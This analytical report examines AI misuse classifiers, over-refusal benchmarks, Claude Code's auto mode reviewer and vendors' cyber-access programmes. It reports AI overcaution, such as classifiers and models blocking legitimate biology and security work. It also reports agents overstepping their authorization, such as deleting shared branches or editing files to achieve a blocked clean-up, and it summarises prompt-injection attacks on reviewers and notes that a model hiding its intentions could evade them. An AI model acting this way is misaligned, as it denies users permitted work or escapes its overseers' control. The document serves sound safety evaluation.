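On 7 August, Anthropic updated its classifier to reduce false alarms on biology requests. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework got through far more often. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so professional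 researchers needed verified access, which has looser safeguards for people whose identity and work Anthropic has checked.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure is probably the August cut reported again, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Neither percentage shows what share of sessions still ended in a fallback, so they can't be used to update the 5% figure from launch.

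The cybersecurity change is harder to interpret. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, yet produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Part of the explanation is a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

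The definition of a false positive may explain part of it. The system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which leaves out harmless requests that fall inside the margin. Anthropic counted those as false positives in the August post. Under the narrower definition, a company could widen its margin, block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives.

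The system card also includes a more direct measure. Anthropic used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of past cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

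### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request. To measure it, researchers usually write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a computer process?", and send them to a model. People or other models then judge whether it answered. The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declined.

The first over-refusal benchmark, XSTest, had 250 handwritten safe prompts. A later one, OR-Bench, had 80,000, and models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more of its harmless requests. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public benchmarks, and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed. The models refused so few prompts from the classic over-refusal benchmarks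 that a low refusal rate on one of them no longer does much to set a model apart.

Refusal rates can also mislead when some of the prompts are risky. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and on one from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models from many providers.

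Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to measure whether models refused the right prompts. Here it is roughly the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts, so it seems the added strictness mainly blocked legitimate work.

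J is a better measure than a raw refusal rate, but it depends on the risk labels being correct. Weidener and colleagues used official lists and databases to label each request by the organism or protein involved. They did not assess whether an answer would help someone cause harm. A model would therefore lose points for helping to design a treatment against a listed toxin.

Developers also often test the model without its classifiers. In Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, over-refusal rates for recent Claude models range from 0% to 1.54%. The original Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.59% in the chat app. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. With the classifier attached, Fable 5 blocked 36% of the exam questions, though these were a different and much smaller set. Someone choosing a model for medical or biological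 work should test the complete product on their own requests.

### How much of the margin was needed

The 85% cut invites an obvious objection. If Anthropic could remove most biology fallbacks in two months, perhaps it never needed them.

Anthropic says the alternative to accepting these false positives was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is a good defence of the launch, because a delay would have left biology users with Opus 4.8, which the fallback gave them anyway, and made everyone else wait. A crude classifier may also need a wide margin because it cannot reliably separate a school question from a dangerous question phrased to look like one.

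The defence gets weaker the longer the margin stays in place. Nor does it show whether the August revision let more harmful requests through. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the post gives no miss rate for either version. Anthropic published more about cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a test of how many harmful examples they flagged. A comparable before-and-after result for biology would help a good deal.

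Even that would not be enough if we took the expected-cost argument literally. Suppose the revision spares a million legitimate users a fallback that costs each of them $1. If one extra miss costs $100 million, as in the earlier example, the revision is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.01 expected misses. If 100 harmful requests arrive over the same period, the catch rate can't fall by more than 0.01 percentage points. To rule out a larger fall with the usual 95% confidence, Anthropic would need to test the new classifier on about 30,000 realistic harmful requests that the old one caught, and the new one would have to catch them all. A developer that insisted on this standard would almost never loosen a classifier.

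Anthropic did not have to meet that requirement, because it could judge requests by their content. Explaining a blood test does not help anyone build a weapon, so the potential harm, H, is close to zero and the probability that the asker is malicious hardly matters. Engineers reason similarly when they remove an industrial alarm that requires no response. Judging by content seems a sounder way to reduce a safety margin than raising a threshold and hoping that few harmful requests get through. It works less well for virology or toxicology, where the same answer can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

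The expected-cost rule also leaves out what people do after a refusal. It treats C as a fixed amount of lost time and assumes that a blocked request does no harm. But The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) describes sessions that stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. When legitimate users leave, the provider loses their business and its safeguards no longer cover their work.

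Malicious users can also switch to another provider. Weidener and colleagues found models that refused almost none of their test prompts, although those models may not be capable enough to provide useful help. A block prevents serious harm only if the person can't get equally good help elsewhere. The case for a very wide margin is therefore strongest when one model is well ahead of its competitors, and it weakens as models with looser safeguards catch up.

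## The case for replacing routine human approval with an automated reviewer

Unlike a misuse classifier, an approval prompt works only if the recipient reads it, and a coding agent can send hundreds in a day. Supporters of automated review think that someone who answers that many is no longer reviewing them. They would give the routine decisions to a classifier and show people only what it can't settle.

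Anthropic says developers get prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users give an agent unrestricted permissions because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. User review was a factor in 105 of their 290 reports of misused file access.

Even an attentive user may not learn much from a prompt, because it shows the command but not its effect. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" has authorised whatever that script contains. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click faster. But the result gives little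 reason to expect that more warnings would make users careful.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer for Claude Code, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. In August the company made it the default on its individual and team plans, and a later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the process in these steps:

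1. Claude Code runs some actions without any review. These include reading and searching files, actions that the user's own narrow allow rules cover, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later in the project's version history.
2. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a separate language model. It gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
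3. If the verdict is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, Claude Code cancels the action and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the person. If the agent is running unattended, it stops.

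The reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also strips out web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker can hide instructions in them (prompt injection). A separate detector scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. These restrictions sometimes remove information the reviewer needs. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

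The reviewer has more than 20 default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion, sending private data outside the organisation and switching off logs. It also has to judge consent, and is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, because the agent may do more than the user meant. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

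### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it raises the miss rate on real overreach from about one in 15 to about one in six. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with 850 harmless ones. The two stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. The share of stopped actions that are dangerous would rise from 1% to 17%, with roughly one more dangerous action missed.

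False positives do less damage here than on a hospital ward, because nobody has to read them. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so each one adds only a retry. But they count towards the limit of 20 blocks. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

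The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

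The company concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise disable prompts, but called it "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The amount of human review that auto mode can replace therefore depends on how many people check carefully.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

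The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, while the testers stopped 6 that auto mode let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped about 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
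| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same commands as the first.

Fatigue within a session accounts for little of the result. Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but if it had stayed at the early rate throughout, the testers would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands instead of 86%. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their everyday work, which would be longer-lasting fatigue. On these figures, though, a company that gave people fewer prompts and changed nothing else could hope to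 detect about 17% of dangerous commands.

The set-up probably makes people look like worse reviewers than they are. A tester in an artificial environment has no files to lose and may want to finish quickly. The same person might check a command more carefully if it could delete their employer's database. Anthropic also paid for the study and had an interest in the result.

The comparison also covers only one kind of error. A reviewer that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocks safe commands, but Anthropic had revised the classifier since then, and a rate from the same study would have answered the question. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone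 through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Even with these allowances, the gap is large. To match the classifier, careful developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

### Single prompts, whole plans and real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the individual prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. A high approval rate can't show that by itself, just as a high override rate can't. OpenAI's automated reviewer doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

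The figure for plans is more informative. People may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than for safety reasons, but they have to read it first. A plan covers a whole piece of work in ordinary language, while a prompt may show one obscure command out of hundreds. The same people who approve commands with little scrutiny therefore seem able to review an agent's work when they are asked about something worth their time.

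Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

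This comparison is much weaker evidence than the tester study, because both figures are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer.

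Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but goes back to checking each action when a session touches production systems, which customers depend on. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm however well people review them.

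### Attacks on the reviewer

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

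Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts even without an approval step.

The same test shows more clearly what a reviewer can add to an OpenAI model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 19% of the time with no approval step and just under 6% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

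Willison described one remaining danger, a software package whose instructions include downloading some files, with a tool that is malicious, before running the tests. Each step looks routine, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop the attack.

### When the user never said what was allowed

Independent researchers found far more misses when requests were vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

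Part of the problem was that the first step of the process let edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents edited the underlying files, with much the same effect. On the remaining 160 actions, the classifier did no better than chance, blocking about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this was a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

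A larger test in November helps explain the failure. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files and didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits.

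The researchers then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, the owner and usually the software component, and gave the reviewers the same actions again. Both kinds of error fell sharply. The figures for misses cover all 143 out-of-scope actions.

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False positives, original request | False positives, scope stated |
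| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a more capable reviewing model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false positives on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

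Asking the user should help most when a request is vague, because they know whose files they meant, but they can supply that knowledge once, at the start. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the scope statements from the answer key, and real users will forget some of the limits they care about. Still, the result is consistent with the figures on plans. People seem to contribute more by setting the terms of the work than by approving individual steps.

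Automated reviewers can also gather evidence that a person answering prompts would not have time to collect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and where it tried to connect. If a reviewing model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, against 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems, including auto mode. When the damage was hidden inside an innocent-looking tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The method works only for effects that a computer can undo, so Caper cuts off outside network access during the trial run.

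### OpenAI's reviewer and the volume of alerts

OpenAI's comparable mode, Auto-review, relies more heavily on a sandbox. Codex can work freely inside it, and a separate agent reviews only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
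| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. Three interruptions are few enough for a person to consider each one properly. The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct or any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those misses too minor to block.

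The 9,280 unreviewed actions are safe only if the sandbox is. OpenAI warns that Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, and that it should complement good sandbox design. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review can't be relied on against a model hiding its intentions, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a dangerous request look innocent.

Anthropic's customers report more frequent blocks, though they measure them in a different unit. According to Vorwerck, one team at Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions. Gusto and Anthropic both treat this as evidence that the classifier is useful. They may be right, but a classifier that blocked harmless actions at random would also produce denials.

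Security operations centres could gain even more from automated triage, since one centre discussed earlier received about 79,000 network alerts a day. If a triage system wrongly passed on 0.4% of harmless alerts, as auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, analysts would have to read about 316 harmless alerts a day. If it also missed 17% of real attacks, it would dismiss about two of the 11 successful attacks the centre knew of over four years. Auto mode's rates may not carry over to network alerts. A triage system would also need inside knowledge to recognise benign triggers, just as a permission reviewer needs to know whose files the agent may delete.

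### The decisions left to people

One experiment gives little support to the claim that automated review also improves human review by saving people's attention for the prompts that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 approved or denied each action themselves. For another group of 44, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants.

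Screening raised the share of prompts about overreach from 39% to 70%, but participants didn't block more of it. Those who saw every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those who saw screened prompts blocked 53.9%. Eighteen prompts in a day may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what screening would do for a developer who faces hundreds. Some of the overreach was also harmless enough that people may have welcomed it. For example, more than four in five participants in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

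*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a longer-term worry, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills and awareness an operator needs when the automation fails. When auto mode interrupts a developer after 20 blocks, the developer may have paid no attention to the session for hours, and must now judge the actions that the classifier blocked.

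Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the reviewer's job by grouping related actions for review, asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and giving them breaks. The tester study isn't evidence against these ideas, because it measured people answering ordinary prompts one at a time. But Mitchell and colleagues don't offer a trial showing that a redesigned job would bring human detection close to 89%. Some of their proposals, such as automated checks before human review, would work well alongside a classifier.

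Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of its customers reserve other actions for human review. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

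Keeping a person in charge of such decisions helps only if that person catches more than the testers did. To check this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which is close to what the vendor did when it swapped in a dangerous command. An organisation could run the same test on its own staff, on the systems they look after, before deciding which approvals to leave to them.

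## The case for letting operators adjust their own controls

The Garner Health manager who stopped auto mode from approving emails was fitting a general control to one company's risks. Supporters of operator control think this should be normal. They say an organisation deploying an AI system knows things about its own work that the provider can't see. They add that it faces different consequences when the control makes a mistake, and that it will abandon a control it can't adjust.

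### What operators know, and what mistakes cost them

A request to reverse-engineer malware reads the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or from someone who wants to reuse the malware. The bank can tell the two apart because it knows which employees do that work. Security operations centres have the same advantage over the companies that write their detection rules, since only an insider can recognise most benign triggers.

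Operators also differ in what errors cost them. To minimize expected cost, a filter should block when the probability of harm exceeds C ÷ (C + H), where C is the cost of a wrong block and H is the cost of a miss. Two hypothetical products might use the same filter for violent text. For a crime-writing tool, a wrong block and an unwanted violent passage might each cost $5, so the filter should block above 50%. For a homework helper for young children, a wrong block might cost $1 and a violent passage $99, so it should block above 1%. Any single threshold the provider picks will be wrong for at least one of these products.

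In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a post on Google's developer forum, RandomGuy complains that the model still blocked strongly worded fiction after the writer had turned the safety settings off. RandomGuy writes of people who do this, "They turn it off because they understand and need to use it." The post makes an exception for dangerous content, which it calls Google's responsibility.

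The exception matters because the cost argument assumes that the operator pays for the misses. In the earlier fraud example, a refusal cost $10 and a fraud cost its victim $1,000, which puts the right threshold at about 1%. An operator that expects to lose only $100 per fraud, through damage to its reputation, would choose about 9% and let through every request between the two thresholds. Even an operator that knows its own business well could therefore choose a threshold that is bad for everyone else. Providers have responded by letting customers set some filters freely but requiring them to apply to change others.

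### Filters that any customer can change

Developers who use Google's Gemini models through its API can set separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the filters). Each filter can be off, which has been the default since Gemini 2.5, or set to one of three levels. "Block few" stops only content with a high probability of being harmful, "block some" also stops medium-probability content, and "block most" also stops low-probability content. Google's *Safety settings* says the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. It also gives the example of a video-game developer who might accept more "dangerous" dialogue than other customers would.

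No customer can switch off the core protections. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, these cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. For cloud customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* also lists a fixed filter for sensitive personal information.

The default setting is also the loosest, so even a careless operator can't reduce filtering below it. But the maker of the homework helper gets no extra filtering unless someone turns it on in the settings.

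In the standard API, these filters act on how likely content is to be harmful and ignore how severe the harm would be. Google notes that "The robot punched me" might be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is arguably worse. An operator therefore can't set the threshold to target rare but severe harm. The cloud version offers a method that uses both probability and severity scores and blocks content when either is high enough.

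The other limit is that in the cloud version, a filter set to off returns no scores, so the operator can't see what it would have flagged. A separate setting returns the scores without blocking anything, which would suit a trial run on the operator's own traffic, but Google restricts it to some customers. Other customers would have to turn on blocking to learn how often the filter is wrong. The results of either test stay valid for a while, because Google doesn't change the configurable filters on a model version it has already released.

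In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or above by default. Customers could change the threshold but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. OpenAI's own API had no comparable settings. Developers could instead use a free moderation tool to score text, then decide what to block.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

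A hate-speech filter mostly affects the operator's own customers, while a cybersecurity safeguard protects strangers whose computers someone might attack. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore loosen their cybersecurity safeguards only for applicants they have verified.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which the company introduced in October. Customers don't need any of them to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

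| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

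Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense members need multi-factor authentication and must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Red Team organisations also need company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized members must add single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

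These rules make sense because anyone who steals a verified tester's login also gets the loosened model. For several of them, though, Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest that it complies. Anthropic can refuse to activate a workspace that still allows API keys, but it can't easily tell whether a company ran its background checks.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. No tier permits extortion, election interference, wiping data or wrecking devices on a large scale, flooding a service to knock it offline, or causing physical damage. Requests in which the user states a malicious purpose are also prohibited at every tier. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, are unchanged.

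Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs separate approval for each service, and the client may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers directly prompt the model with looser safeguards. Without that rule, one approved company could open that model to thousands of people nobody had checked.

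Supporters of operator control ask for much more than this. Anthropic decides which of three positions the customer gets, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Delays, exclusions and identity checks

Companies often discover that they need to analyse malware when it is already on their network, and two days is a long time to wait at that point. The wait has also been unpredictable. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the programme's page, gave a target of two business days. When Anthropic introduced the tiers in October, it aimed for seven business days. The current two-day target applies only to Defense, and Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

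Some applicants have had quick decisions. After Claude refused to discuss a worm, AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, applied at noon under the earlier single-tier programme and was approved at 3.27 that afternoon. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes waiting a few days. These accounts don't establish the typical wait, because both come from people who chose to write about being approved, and neither was dealing with a network intrusion at the time.

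While Anthropic reviews an application for an upper tier, it gives the applicant access to any lower tier they qualify for. Its general models also remain available for sorting alerts and patching. Applying before anything goes wrong is the practical answer, and a large security team can easily do so. A small company with no security staff is much less likely to have thought of it.

In Anthropic's API console, even an approved Red Team or Specialized organisation loses access in every workspace while it is over its user limit, and every administrator counts towards that limit. A company that adds staff during an attack could therefore lock out the people already responding. It is also not allowed to add anyone outside the team named in its application.

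The evidence requirements favour established firms, and individuals can qualify only for Defense. A penetration-testing company can qualify for Red Team by showing an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent client work. Small firms can qualify this way, but a capable newcomer could be rejected only because its registration is less than a year old.

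Foreign applicants face other obstacles. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every Specialized application with the US government. A power company abroad might reasonably dislike a foreign government examining how it tests its grid. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can" and is working with the US government to admit more organisations outside the US.

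Individuals must also show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Some legitimate researchers will refuse, particularly those who publish under a pseudonym. A provider probably can't drop the requirement altogether, because an attacker can easily claim to be a defender. But an ID proves only who someone is. A dishonest employee with a valid passport would pass, so the provider also has to monitor what people do after approval.

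### OpenAI's tiers and the model's own refusals

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply. Red is for organisations and gives access to models OpenAI has trained specially for security work.

OpenAI tested the difference on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these completion rates:

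| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removes only the separate system that screens requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's training also makes it refuse, and no customer setting changes that, so OpenAI had to train a different model. An operator who has switched off a filter may therefore still have most of the refusals. Security researchers with Red access had complained of this with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue could still be useful to someone analysing malware, because the 2.0% comes from a test that used the kind of request Red exists for.

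The two companies also differ in what happens after approval. On Anthropic's individual and team plans, looser safeguards take effect automatically, and on a team plan they apply to every user. With Daybreak, an administrator has to enable access for particular people or projects. According to OpenAI, users of the Codex app then have to turn on a toggle that is off by default. These extra steps are more trouble, but they keep the usual safeguards in place for ordinary coding.

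Blue also leaves the standard safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so users who want looser safeguards and fewer refusals must use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

Daybreak attracts much the same objections as Anthropic's programme. It isn't available in every region. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that they must pass a government ID check. If verification fails, support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised but told those affected to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

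OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Even an honest security team's agent could attack the wrong system. The company therefore urges Daybreak customers to run agents in a sandbox and have Auto-review check their actions instead of giving them full access. This seems sensible because the customer loosens the control that was blocking its work but tightens another that limits the damage from mistakes, so outsiders keep some protection.

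### Narrower access for biologists

Both companies are more cautious with biology. In August 2026 Anthropic offered free subscriptions to 10,000 scientists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* requires the head of a lab at an academic or nonprofit institution to verify their position before adding their team. Verification gives them more use of Claude but doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. That month Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, and promised to close the gap through a separate form of trusted access.

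OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. It considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". Applicants must also prove their affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences*. An independent security researcher can apply for Blue or Defense, but an independent biologist has no similar route through this program. This restriction fits the expected-cost rule if a missed case of misuse could do far more harm in biology than in security, though it will shut out some people doing useful work.

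### Moving the alert queue to the customer

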